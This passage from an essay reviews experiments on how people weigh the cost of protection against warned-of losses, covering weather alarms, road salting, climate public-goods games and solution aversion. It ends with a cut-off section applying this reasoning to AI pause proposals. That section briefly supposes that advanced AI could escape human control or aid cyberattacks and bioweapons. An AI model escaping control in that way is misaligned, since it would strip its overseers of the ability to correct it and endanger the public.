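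Thaler also let people buy cards before guessing the deck. They bought too many weak cards and too few strong ones. This resembles the overpayment for poor hints in the gremlin experiment, but the strength of the evidence cannot explain all the results there. White hints from an all-honest group and from a group with some black-swamp gremlins are equally strong, because both are certain to be true. Yet more than five times as many people paid for protection after the second kind. Thaler's model also predicts that people's estimates become correct as evidence approaches certainty. For conclusive hints, a better explanation is that people were confused about which gremlins could mislead them.

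### If protection had cost fifteen dollars

Protection always cost $5, and an unprotected black ball always cost $20. The expected cost of an error varied only because Ugarov and colleagues changed the share of black balls and the gremlins' error rates. Their experiment therefore shows how people respond to changes in probability, but not to more expensive protection or a larger loss from ignoring a warning.

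This matters most for needless purchases of protection, which the low price may have encouraged. One person almost always bought protection "because it only cost $5", and another thought there was "no big harm" in buying it. If protection had cost $15, the break-even probability would have been 75%, and each needless purchase would have wasted $15 instead of $5. Ignoring a conclusive warning would have cost only $5 more than heeding it. People who bought protection whenever they were in doubt might have stopped at that price, or carried on and lost three times as much.

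## Weather warnings with a price on acting

In the gremlin experiment, people could see how often each group would be wrong. Users of weather warnings usually have to learn that from experience, and they may stop paying for protection after too many false alarms. In several experiments, people faced this problem repeatedly, deciding after each forecast whether to buy protection.

### Warning less often to be believed more

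Roulston and Smith worked out when a forecaster should issue warnings if false alarms make people less likely to act on them. In the standard model, everyone acts on every warning, so the forecaster should warn whenever the probability of danger exceeds C/L, the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. Roulston and Smith added a compliance rate, q, the probability that a user acts on a warning, and assumed that q rises as false alarms become rarer.

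Suppose the forecaster warns whenever the chance of danger is above w, and every chance from 0 to 100% is equally common. The average cost to a user, as a share of L, is then

1/2 + q × c × (1 − w) − q × (1 − w²) / 2

where c is C/L. The first term is what users lose if nobody ever acts. The second is what they spend on responding to warnings, and the third is the loss that responding prevents.

In the simplest version, q equals w, so a forecaster who warns at 10% persuades 10% of users and one who warns at 60% persuades 60%. The cost is then lowest when

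w = [2c + √(4c² − 6c + 3)] / 3

With C at 10 and L at 100, the best threshold is 59%, almost six times the break-even probability:

| Forecaster warns above | Warnings that are false | Users who comply | Average cost per occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 100% | 9.5 |
| 10% | 45% | 10% | 46.0 |
| 59% | 21% | 59% | 33.2 |
| Never | – | – | 50.0 |

Raising the threshold saves these distrustful users 28%, but they still lose far more than users who heed every warning. Roulston and Smith note that the UK Met Office used a threshold of about 60% for early warnings of severe weather, which looks much too high unless many people ignore warnings.

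Their further calculations weaken that defence. Confident forecasts of severe weather are rare, and when Roulston and Smith allowed for this, 60% was the best threshold only for users who were very intolerant of false alarms. For those users, raising the threshold saved less than 5%, because they respond only to near-certain warnings, which forecasters can seldom issue.

The simplest version also assumes an extreme reaction, in which 90% of people ignore a system whose warnings are true more often than not. Roulston and Smith allow for milder reactions by setting q equal to w raised to a power. With a power of 0.2, 63% of people would comply when the threshold is 10%, and the best threshold would be about 33%.

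Roulston and Smith admit that the real relationship between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood. In their model, this relationship doesn't depend on the cost of acting, so people lose patience with evacuation orders no faster than with advice to carry an umbrella. Nobody in the model acts without a warning, so the only mistake users can make is to protect themselves too little.

### Salting the roads

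*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes three experiments that appear to be the ones Susan Joslyn and LeClerc published in 2012. University of Washington students played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 winter nights, they saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to spend $1,000 of a virtual budget on salt. If they didn't and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $6,000 penalty. The break-even probability was therefore 16.7%. Since the forecasts used whole percentages, the best policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%.

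The first experiment had 304 participants, and LeClerc analysed data from 284. Some saw only the expected temperature. Others also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of days out of 100, and a fourth group saw advice from a computer that applied the 17% rule. Everyone had 60 nights of fairly accurate forecasts and 60 nights of less accurate ones, in one order or the other. These are the salting rates for people who had the accurate forecasts first:

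| Chance of freezing | No chance stated | Chance stated | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | 26% | 16% | 0% |
| 17% or more | 70% | 77% | 100% |

People made both kinds of mistake, but they more often failed to salt the roads when they should have. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, they left the roads untreated 55% of the time. When it was between 10% and 16%, they salted needlessly 21% of the time.

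Stating the chance of freezing improved decisions overall but made this under-response worse. On nights with a 17% to 23% chance, people who saw a percentage left the roads untreated 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only a temperature. LeClerc suggests that a probability just above 17% seemed too low to justify paying to treat the roads.

With the accurate forecasts, these mistakes raised participants' expected cost to $1,035 a night, compared with $924 for the best policy. Salting every night cost $1,000, so participants would have done better to ignore the forecasts and always salt. With the less accurate forecasts, the chance of freezing was never below 26%, so the best policy was to salt every night. Participants' decisions cost $1,412 a night, and all of the excess over $1,000 came from salting too little.

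LeClerc's main explanation is that people tend to gamble when they have to choose between a certain loss and a possible larger one. But the way the researchers paid people also encouraged gambling. Participants earned $1 for every $1,000 left in their budget above $24,000. Someone who salted every night finished with exactly $24,000 and earned nothing, the same as someone who finished with less. Gambling could therefore earn them money at no financial risk. Many participants ran out of virtual money before the end, after which they had no financial reason to choose well. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people naturally buy too little protection.

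A few participants said how high the chance of freezing had to be before they salted. Their answers averaged 31% among those who saw percentages and 27 days in 100 among those who saw frequencies. On the logarithmic scale used for the fault detector, these thresholds are between half and two thirds of the way from even odds to the correct threshold. Students adjusted less to penalties with the fault detector, moving 26% of the way. But of the 155 people who saw the chance of freezing, only two described weighing the cost of salt against the penalty.

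Explaining the arithmetic did not help much. In the second experiment, with 169 students, some read that salting breaks even at a 16.67% chance of freezing and that the computer would advise them to salt at 17% or above. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, these students left the roads untreated 48% of the time, compared with 52% for people who had no advice. A third experiment, with 178 students, combined the advice with a stated chance of freezing. This improved decisions overall, but in the same range people still failed to salt more than half the time.

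### Fewer false alarms, more misses

The computer's advice to salt was unnecessary on 25 of 42 nights with accurate forecasts, and participants followed it for an average of three nights before abandoning it. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested whether people would trust the advice more if it gave fewer false alarms. They had 388 students play a 60-night version of the game and analysed data from 354. Salt still cost $1,000, but the penalty was now $5,000, so the break-even probability was 20%.

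For different groups, the computer advised salting when the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. Half the people who got advice also saw the chance itself. LeClerc's dissertation gives these results, with expected costs per night:

| Advice to salt begins at | Advice to salt that was false | Freezes missed | Cost of always obeying | Actual cost, advice only | Actual cost, advice and chance |
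|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 of 18 | $963 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 of 18 | $920 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 of 18 | $963 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 of 18 | $1,138 | $1,042 | $997 |

People made the worst decisions when the computer gave the most false alarms. But raising the threshold from 20% to 30%, as Roulston and Smith's model would recommend, made no detectable difference to their decisions, their trust in the forecast or how closely they followed the advice. Showing them the chance of freezing helped more, saving $59 a night at the 20% threshold.

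People whose computer advised salting only when the chance reached 40% did better than they would have by following its advice, because they often salted without being told to. Users who know the cost and the penalty can make up for a badly set warning threshold, but Roulston and Smith's model does not allow for this.

This was a mild test of the cry-wolf effect, because the share of false alarms ranged only from 53% to 68%. Even at the lowest rate, advice to salt was wrong more often than right. Misses also increased as false alarms fell, so any trust gained from fewer false alarms could have been lost when the roads froze without warning.

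LeClerc gives a compliance score for this experiment instead of separate salting rates, but the costs show that people sometimes left roads untreated when they should have salted. Someone whose only mistake was salting on all 15 nights when it wasn't worthwhile would have spent $80 a night more than necessary. People who had only the advice, with the threshold at 20%, spent $130 a night more than necessary, so at least $50 of that came from leaving roads untreated.

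However, LeClerc excluded anyone who had salted every night, reasoning that they were probably just securing a minimum cash prize. Salting every night cost $1,000 a night, which was better than the average in every group that had only the advice. Excluding these people makes the participants look less cautious and less successful than they were.

### One very cold night

In another version of the game, with 286 students in the analysis, LeClerc added the risk of a rare and more harmful event. A temperature of 0°F or below brought a $12,000 penalty unless the manager had bought special salt for $2,000. One night carried a real risk of such cold, which LeClerc set at 10%, 17%, 24% or 31% for different groups. Some people saw this percentage, some saw only the expected temperature, and others saw how the odds of extreme cold compared with those on a typical winter night, such as 13.5 times greater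 when the risk was 31%.

| Risk of 0°F or below | Bought special salt: percentage shown | Temperature only | Comparison with a typical night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 28% | 41% |
| 17% | 17% | 38% | 65% |
| 24% | 18% | 74% | 91% |
| 31% | 29% | 83% | 91% |

At a 31% risk, about three times as many people bought protection when they saw the comparison with a typical night as when they saw the percentage, although the cost, the penalty and the danger were the same. Each group had only about 24 people, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

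LeClerc divides the special salt's $2,000 cost by $12,000 to get a break-even probability of 17%, and so counts purchases at a 10% risk as mistakes. This overlooks the cost of the ordinary salt. The forecast was between 2°F and 6°F, so a freeze was practically certain and people needed at least the ordinary salt, which cost $1,000. The special salt cost only $1,000 more, so it was worth buying at any risk above about 8%. On this calculation, everyone should have bought it that night, and the only mistake was buying too little protection, which people who saw the percentage did most often.

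### Probabilities or instructions

The salting experiments used one or two cost-loss ratios, all of them low. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested both a low and a high ratio. They had 240 students at a US university play 100 rounds of a game in which they could lose 100 tokens in each round. Avoiding the risk cost half of the students 25 tokens and the rest 75, so the break-even probability of a loss was 25% or 75%. Students received 150 tokens each round, and 1,000 tokens were worth $1. They earned about $17 on average, including $5 for turning up.

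Everyone knew that the chance of a loss would average 50%. One group at each price learned nothing more. The others got a forecast each round, either as the exact probability, as a recommendation to take the risk or pay, or as both. The researchers told people that following the recommendations would earn them the most on average. The rates of optimal choices that Bolton and Katok report imply these mistakes:

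| Forecast | Protection costs 25: too little | Protection costs 25: too much | Protection costs 75: too little | Protection costs 75: too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 22% | 6% | 12% | 19% |
| Recommendation | 13% | 32% | 38% | 14% |
| Both | 17% | 9% | 18% | 17% |

"Too little" is the rate at which people took the risk in rounds where paying was worthwhile, and "too much" is the rate at which they paid in rounds where it wasn't.

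People who saw probabilities behaved as partial adjustment predicts, mostly buying too little protection when it was cheap and too much when it was expensive. If the chances of a loss were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, as Bolton and Katok's benchmarks imply, they bought protection about as often as if the break-even probabilities had been 40% and 64% instead of 25% and 75%. That is an adjustment share of about 44%. A general dislike of risk cannot explain this pattern, because it would have led people to buy more protection at both prices.

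People who saw only recommendations made the opposite mistakes. They paid for protection in about 73% of rounds when it was cheap and 26% when it was expensive, close to the ideal 75% and 25%. But they often paid in the wrong rounds, because they didn't change their decision when the forecast warranted it.

The rates also give an estimate of how much people lost. With cheap protection, perfect use of the forecasts would have cost an average of 21.9 tokens a round, compared with 25 for paying every time. With expensive protection, it would have cost 46.9, compared with 50 for never paying. At either price, people who saw only recommendations lost about 5 tokens a round more than the ideal, so they did slightly worse than someone who ignored the forecasts and made the same choice every round. Those who saw probabilities lost between about 1 and 6 tokens more than the ideal, depending on how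 close their mistakes were to the break-even point.

A participant who used the forecasts perfectly would have earned only about 31 cents more over the whole session than one who ignored them, so people had little reason to work out the best rule.

### Why recommendations lost their force

With no forecast, the best choice is to pay for protection when it costs 25 and to take the risk when it costs 75. Bolton and Katok call this the status quo action and the alternative the siren action. People followed 86% to 87% of recommendations to take the status quo action but only 62% to 68% of recommendations to switch to the siren action. When people saw probabilities instead of recommendations, they switched 88% to 94% of the time when doing so was worthwhile.

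Bolton and Katok traced part of the difference to forecasts that had turned out wrong. They counted a forecast as a false alarm if the action it implied was a mistake, including when a person took a risk as advised and then lost. In their statistical model, each earlier false alarm lowered the odds of following a forecast that implied changing course by about 9% if people saw only recommendations, and by about 5% if they saw probabilities. Some people saw more false alarms than others by chance, so this is better evidence than a comparison between towns with different weather. But each person's total grew as the game went on, so the effect of false alarms is hard to separate from that of practice.

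A recommendation to pay looks like a mistake if no loss follows, because it doesn't include any uncertainty. A stated 80% chance of a loss also means a 20% chance of no loss. People who see a probability can also judge each round for themselves, so their decisions depend less on whether they trust the adviser.

People also distrusted the wrong recommendations. If the chances of a loss were spread evenly, recommendations to stick with the status quo were wrong 37.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for recommendations to change course. About nine in ten false alarms therefore came from the status quo advice. Yet people kept following that advice, probably because they would have done the same thing anyway, and ignored the more reliable advice to change course.

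False alarms can lead to too much protection as well as too little. People who stopped trusting the recommendations went back to taking the risk when protection cost 75. When it cost 25, they went back to paying for it, even when the danger was low.

A second study, with 118 students at a Texas university, tested whether people would trust recommendations more if they knew the advice came from comparing the cost of acting with the expected loss. The explanation slightly reduced the effect of false alarms but did not clearly increase how often people made the best choice. LeClerc's explanations of the salting advice had also been disappointing.

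### Naming a price for protection

Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, asked 2,000 UK residents the most they would pay for protection. In each of ten imaginary seasons, participants had 500 points, worth £5, and would lose them all if the season brought extreme weather. They saw a forecast, such as a 70% chance of an extreme season, with a warning attached if the chance was 60% or more, and then named their maximum price. After the last season, the computer picked one season to count and drew a random price for protection, as with the gremlins' hints.

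For the first nine seasons, a third of the participants had accurate forecasts, a third had forecasts that gave many false alarms, and a third had forecasts that missed many extreme seasons. In the tenth season, everyone had an accurate forecast, though nobody told them so. The average maximum prices in that season were:

| Earlier forecasts | After a warning | After no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 | 170 |
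| Many false alarms | 305 | 170 |
| Many misses | 349 | 202 |
| Average value of protection | about 363 | about 138 |

The last row shows what protection was worth to someone who believed the forecast and cared only about average earnings. Even people with accurate forecasts offered too little for protection after a warning and too much without one. Dislike of risk could explain offering too much, but not offering too little.

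False alarms reduced what people would pay for protection after a warning by 25 points, or about 8%. This is a small drop, given that only about 42% of earlier warnings had come true in the group with many false alarms. At that rate, protection was worth 211 points rather than 305. But nine seasons are not much evidence, and the latest forecast included a probability, so it was reasonable for people to give that probability some weight.

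However, the effect lasted. False alarms in the first three seasons reduced offers in the tenth season about as much as false alarms in the last three did. Misses had more effect when they were recent.

A drop of this size would change few decisions. Someone whose limit falls from 330 to 305 points will still buy protection at 100 and refuse it at 400, and will decide differently only if the price is between 305 and 330. False alarms are therefore most likely to stop people acting when protection already costs close to the most they would pay. The effect is also far weaker than in the simplest version of Roulston and Smith's model, where compliance falls from 59% to 10% as the share of false warnings rises from 21% to 45%. The share rose further in this experiment, from about 25% to 58%. The weaker effect favours warning thresholds much closer to C/L than 59%, at least for people who see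 a probability with the warning.

Evidence from real storms is mixed. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues cite several studies that found people were less likely to shelter from tornadoes after more false alarms, and others on hurricanes and tornadoes that found no clear effect. A 1991 analysis by Baker, which LeClerc describes, found that most people who had evacuated unnecessarily for a hurricane would evacuate again. These studies are hard to interpret because places with many false alarms may also differ in how dangerous their weather is and how residents feel about risk.

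## When the remedy is a policy or a shared sacrifice

A company that salts its roads pays for the salt and is the one that avoids the penalty. Flood barriers, pollution limits and bans on dangerous products also protect people who contributed nothing to them. Anyone deciding whether to contribute to such a remedy has to consider both how likely the danger is and what other people will do.

Suppose one person's contribution costs C and lowers everyone's chance of losing L by an amount d. The contribution is worthwhile for a group of N people when N × d × L is greater than C, but the contributor personally saves only d × L. In a group of ten, a contribution that costs €1 and saves the group €2 saves the contributor only 20 cents. Economists use the term free-riding for leaving others to pay for a benefit that one will share. A free-rider may believe the warning completely, so a weak collective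 response doesn't prove that people doubt the danger.

### Raising €120

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) turned this problem into a game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Players in thirty groups of six each started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing all their remaining money, depending on the group.

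Reaching the target takes an average of €20 from each player. These are the results, next to what a player would keep on average:

| Chance of loss if the target is missed | Kept if everyone pays €20 | Kept if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

A fair share costs a player €20 and protects against the risk of losing €40, so paying it breaks even when the probability of loss is 50%. The groups facing a 10% risk were right not to raise the money, and at 50% the choice made no difference to average earnings. Of the 24 groups that missed the target, only the five facing a 90% risk were clearly worse off for it.

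Players may have had another reason to give besides protecting their savings. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which later used the 90% version as a baseline, the money in a successful fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change.

The five failures at 90% could have happened even if players took the risk into account. Suppose a player is choosing between paying €20 and paying nothing. If the others will raise €100, paying secures the target and lifts the player's average earnings from €4 to €20. If the others will fall far short, paying cuts those earnings from €4 to €2. If the others will raise €120 on their own, the player wastes €20. Across these cases, paying is worthwhile only when the chance that the €20 is decisive exceeds the chance that it is unnecessary by more than 11 percentage points.

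A player who fully accepted the 90% risk could therefore hold back, either because the others seemed unlikely to pay or because they seemed likely to pay enough without help. At a 50% risk, paying €20 never raises a player's average earnings, even when the payment is decisive, and it is expected to lower them if the player is at all unsure what the others will do. That may be why only one group succeeded.

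Later experiments suggest that coordination was the main difficulty in the 90% version of the earlier game. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, used the same sums in dollars and the same ten rounds, but let players propose a group target and pledge an amount. Nine of ten groups reached $120. Players in groups that failed were certain to lose 90% of their remaining money, which matched the average loss in the earlier version. A certain loss gives people less reason to gamble, so communication may not fully explain the groups' success.

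Another experiment, by Tavoni and colleagues, better isolates the effect of communication. As Hurlstone and colleagues describe it, software made three players contribute the maximum in the first three rounds and let the other three keep all their money, leaving the second group richer. Without communication, the richer players went on giving much less than the poorer ones. Groups were much more likely to reach the target when players could make pledges, because the richer players could promise to make up the difference.

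*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that communication kept cooperative players contributing after their group had fallen behind, but did not change the behavior of committed free-riders.

### When nobody knows how much is enough

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to raise, but with many real dangers nobody knows how much protection is enough. Barrett and Dannenberg studied this uncertainty in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), using 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each for a common pool, and every chip in the pool paid each member of the group €0.05. If the pool held too few chips, everyone in the group lost about €15.

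Half the groups knew that 150 chips would be enough. For the others, a computerised wheel picked the required number, from 100 to 200, after they had bought their chips. The loss was either exactly €15 or a random amount between €10 and €20. Before buying, students proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

| Chips required | Loss per person | Average target proposed | Total pledged | Total bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
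|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10–20 | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €15 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, although in every version of the game a group that bought too few chips was certain to lose something. Groups did much worse when they were unsure how many chips were required. Of the 20 groups in that position, 16 bought too few to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the other four had at most a 20% chance.

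The incentives explain why. If a group needs exactly 150 chips and everyone else has paid their share, a student who withholds an expensive chip saves €1 and loses €15. When the required number could be anything from 100 to 200, each chip above 100 lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer. Adding the 5-cent payment, the buyer gets back 20 cents for €1, while all ten students together get €2.

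Buying 200 chips would still have been best for the group. Each student would have finished with €30, compared with €16 if nobody bought any.

The students seem to have understood the danger. When Barrett and Dannenberg asked them afterwards to estimate the required number and the loss, their answers were about right on average. They also proposed higher targets when the required number was uncertain. More than a third bought exactly ten chips, the number available at the lower price, and nearly a third bought none. Risk-averse students contributed no more than others. The students' behaviour looks much more like free-riding than failure to take the warning seriously.

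### How precise a warning has to be

Narrowing the range makes each chip more valuable to the person who buys it. If the required number lies in a range R chips wide, an extra chip within that range lowers the chance of the €15 loss by 1/R. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 directly, so buying it pays when

15 / R > 0.95

or when the range is narrower than about 16 chips. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction with 500 students and five ranges:

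| Chips required | What a needed expensive chip returns to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought as many chips as they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups with a range of 145–155 each had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. The first and last rows match the earlier paper's results, so they probably describe the same groups and add no new evidence. The three rows between them show that success disappeared where the theory predicted.

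This response to incentives looks much sharper than the one people made when setting an alarm, partly because a few people holding back can leave a group short of the required number. Individual purchases changed more gradually, moving towards zero or ten chips as the range widened.

Hurlstone and colleagues then tested a warning that arrived halfway through their ten-round game. Some groups knew all along that they needed $120. Others knew only that the target was somewhere between $0 and $240. In two further conditions, the range narrowed after the fifth round, to $84–156 or $108–132. Each condition had ten groups.

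| Target | Best total for the group | Total if players consider only themselves | Average raised | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $120 | $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $107 | $11 | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 | $156 | $99 | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 | $132 | $125 | $124 | 61% |

In the second row, groups with the widest range usually had less than a 50% chance of avoiding the loss, but they raised almost exactly the amount that was best for them. Guaranteeing success would have taken all their money. A group can therefore respond sensibly to a warning and still be likely to suffer the disaster.

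The narrow warning led groups to contribute more in the second half of the game, while the wide one made no clear difference. The narrow warning may also have raised the success rate from 42% to 61%, but with so few groups this difference could easily be due to chance.

Only two of the ten groups with the narrow warning raised the $132 that would have made them safe. Paying $20 each gave a group an even chance of safety and left its members with an average of $11, while paying $22 each would have left them with $18 for certain. The groups clearly gave too little for their collective good, but their members did not give too little for their own, because once the fund reached about $125, giving another dollar cost a player more than it could be expected to return to that player. Self-interest doesn't fully explain what players gave, though, since those with the widest range gave about nine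 times as much as was in their own interest.

In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when it knew the target, and groups did worst when they did not know how likely the different targets were. But Hurlstone and colleagues cite evidence that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold.

### Doubting a problem because of its solution

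The researchers told the players in these games the rules, so the players had no reason to dispute the danger. Outside the laboratory, people have to judge for themselves how serious a problem is, and their opinion of the remedy may affect that judgement. Campbell and Kay (2014) argued in *Solution Aversion* that people doubt a problem more when they dislike the solution most often proposed for it. The paper reported four studies, three on environmental science and one on crime.

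In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. They then evaluated a policy for dealing with it. One version emphasised a carbon tax or other regulation, and the other emphasised the free market, including innovative green technology. The researchers asked participants how much they thought temperatures would rise.

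Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) reports that 22% of Republicans thought the rise would be at least as large as the statement said when the policy was regulation, compared with 55% when the policy relied on the free market. The policy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

The crime study tested for the same effect among liberals. People who favoured gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of violent home break-ins when the proposed solution was looser gun laws. If this result is right, solution aversion appears in liberals as well as conservatives when a remedy conflicts with their politics.

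The gap of 33 percentage points among Republicans comes from a small experiment. The three experiments that Duke Today describes had between 120 and 188 participants each, and the climate experiment split its Republicans between two policies. If there were 30 Republicans in each group, the margin of error would be about 23 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 10 to 56 points. The researchers called for larger samples.

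The result could also reflect distrust rather than wishful thinking. A reader who sees a forecast next to a proposed carbon tax may suspect that the forecaster exaggerated the problem to promote the tax, and it can be reasonable to distrust someone with a motive to exaggerate. The experiment does not show whether people doubted the forecast because they disliked the tax or because they distrusted whoever presented the two together.

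The measure was also strict. Someone who expected a rise of three degrees would have counted as rejecting the statement, even though they believed the planet was warming quickly.

### Support and doubt from later studies

*Not My Pandemic* extended the idea to COVID-19 in an experiment with 438 Americans. Conservatives were more likely to dismiss the disease's risks when the researchers highlighted government regulation, and liberals were less likely to support emergency authorisation of vaccines when the researchers highlighted market-oriented solutions.

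The conservatives' response fits solution aversion well, because the remedy affected how they judged the danger. The liberals' response is weaker evidence, because people can oppose a vaccine authorisation without doubting that the disease is dangerous. It shows only that how a solution was described affected support for a policy.

A much larger study counts against the general idea that people deny climate change because it suits them. Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, surveyed 4,000 US adults and did not find the effects they had predicted. They had set out their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards.

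Stoetzer and Zimmermann did not test whether changing the proposed policy changes people's beliefs, so their study is not a failed replication of Campbell and Kay. But it is a reason to be cautious about the original result, which depends on a similar kind of motivated reasoning and a much smaller sample. Solution aversion is plausible and has some experimental support, but the 33-point gap is not a reliable measure of its size.

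### A lower estimate of the danger

Solution aversion makes a danger seem less likely or less serious to people who dislike the remedy. They may then compare that lower estimate with the cost of acting, so the cost affects their decision twice. In partial adjustment, by contrast, people give too little weight to the cost when they decide whether to act.

Adjusting too little for costs and doubting a danger because its remedy is unwelcome can lead to opposite decisions when the remedy is expensive. Suppose responding costs 60, the potential loss is 100 and the chance of danger is 70%. The break-even probability is 60%, so the warning is worth heeding. One person knows the chance is 70% but makes only 26% of the adjustment that the costs require, as students did with the fault detector. This person acts on anything above 53%, and so heeds the warning. Another applies the correct 60% rule but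 dislikes the remedy so much that they halve the odds of danger. They put the chance at 54% and ignore the warning.

When a remedy is a small sacrifice compared with the loss, both errors make people respond too little. Adjusting too little has the larger effect, because it makes a person wait for a much higher chance of danger than necessary. A person who halves the odds misses only warnings slightly above the break-even point.

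Researchers can separate solution aversion from partial adjustment by asking people how likely they think the danger is, as well as whether they would act. If people's estimates fall when only the remedy changes, partial adjustment cannot be the explanation. Most of the alarm experiments could not have detected solution aversion, because they showed participants the probabilities or never varied the remedy.

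Campbell and Kay varied whether the policy suited participants' politics, and did not vary cost in the usual sense either. A carbon tax need not cost a participant more than subsidised green technology, and participants paid for neither. The experiment therefore does not show that people would doubt a danger more if the same policy became more expensive.

Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest that a financial cost is not enough by itself to distort people's estimates of danger. Students estimated the danger accurately even when they had a strong reason not to pay for protection. But they had read the rules and tried out the spinning wheel, and the game, which used poker chips, did not involve a politically disputed issue.

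### What people say about cost

Psychologists have also studied response cost by asking people how burdensome they think a precaution is. Much of this work uses protection motivation theory, which Ronald Rogers introduced in 1975 to explain how people respond to health threats. According to the theory, people are more likely to protect themselves if they think a danger is severe and likely to affect them, believe the precaution works, and feel able to carry it out. They are less likely to do so if they find the precaution burdensome or enjoy the risky behaviour.

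*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Protection Motivation Theory* combined 65 studies of more than 20 health issues, with about 30,000 participants. The average effect across the parts of the theory was moderate, at 0.52 standard deviations. This result generally supports the theory, but it does not show how much cost matters because it averages several factors together.

A later analysis of COVID-19 research does separate them. *Meta-analysis on application of Protection Motivation Theory in preventive behaviors against COVID-19* reports how strongly each belief predicted people's motivation to protect themselves:

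| Belief | Standardised coefficient |
|---|---|
| I can carry out the precaution | 0.270 |
| The precaution works | 0.251 |
| The disease is severe | 0.197 |
| I am vulnerable to it | 0.160 |
| The precaution is costly | −0.074 |

Perceived cost was the weakest of the five. If the last figure were a simple correlation, it would mean that 46% of people are motivated when they think the cost is high and 54% when they think it is low. Taken at face value, this suggests that lowering the cost of precautions would do very little to motivate people.

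The experiments with masks and gloves suggest the opposite, since far fewer people complied when the equipment was harder to get. The findings may differ partly because most COVID-19 precautions, such as washing hands, are easy for nearly everyone. If almost nobody finds a precaution hard, differences in difficulty cannot explain much of the variation in behaviour, even if making the precaution much harder would cause most people to stop.

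The coefficients are also correlational, so they don't establish which beliefs cause which. People who wear a mask every day may get used to it and then rate it as less of a burden, and people who already oppose masks may exaggerate the inconvenience to justify not wearing one. Either would make cost look more important than it is. Errors in how people answer the cost questions would instead make it look less important.

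The best evidence comes from experiments that changed what people believed. *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?* combined such experiments and found that making a danger seem greater usually had only a small effect by itself. The effect was larger when researchers also reduced the cost of responding, or increased people's confidence that the precaution worked or that they could carry it out.

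Raising people's sense of risk together with both kinds of confidence had the largest effect, 0.98 standard deviations for intentions and 0.45 for behaviour, so intentions changed about twice as much as behaviour. The benefit of reducing costs is less certain than it would be if a single experiment had varied both cost and risk, because the experiments being compared may also differ in other ways.

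Studies of this kind mostly cover precautions that people take for themselves. With a shared remedy, people may hold two different beliefs about whether it works. For example, a person may believe that a carbon tax would reduce emissions if every country adopted one, but that their own country's tax would make almost no difference. Asking only whether carbon taxes work would miss the second belief, which encourages free-riding.

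## AI risk warnings that call for regulation or a pause

Advanced AI systems could escape human control, or help someone carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. People have proposed several remedies, the most drastic of which is a pause in AI development. Milder ones include compulsory safety tests and limits on using AI to speed up AI research. All of them may have drawbacks, such as slower growth, later medical advances or a smaller lead over China. Like a carbon tax, a pause would also protect people who gave up nothing for it.

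Most of the experiments had fixed probabilities and payoffs. With AI, people disagree about the chance of a catastrophe, the cost of preventing one and whether the proposed remedies would work. It is still possible to calculate what someone with a given set of beliefs should do.

### What a pause would have to achieve

Acting on a warning that calls for an AI pause is worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe is above C/(eL), where C is what each person gives up for the pause, L is what each person loses in a catastrophe, and e is the share of the risk that the pause removes.

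US policymakers value existing lives at about $10 million each, which provides a starting point for L, the loss if an ignored warning proves right. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that at that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual GDP per person.

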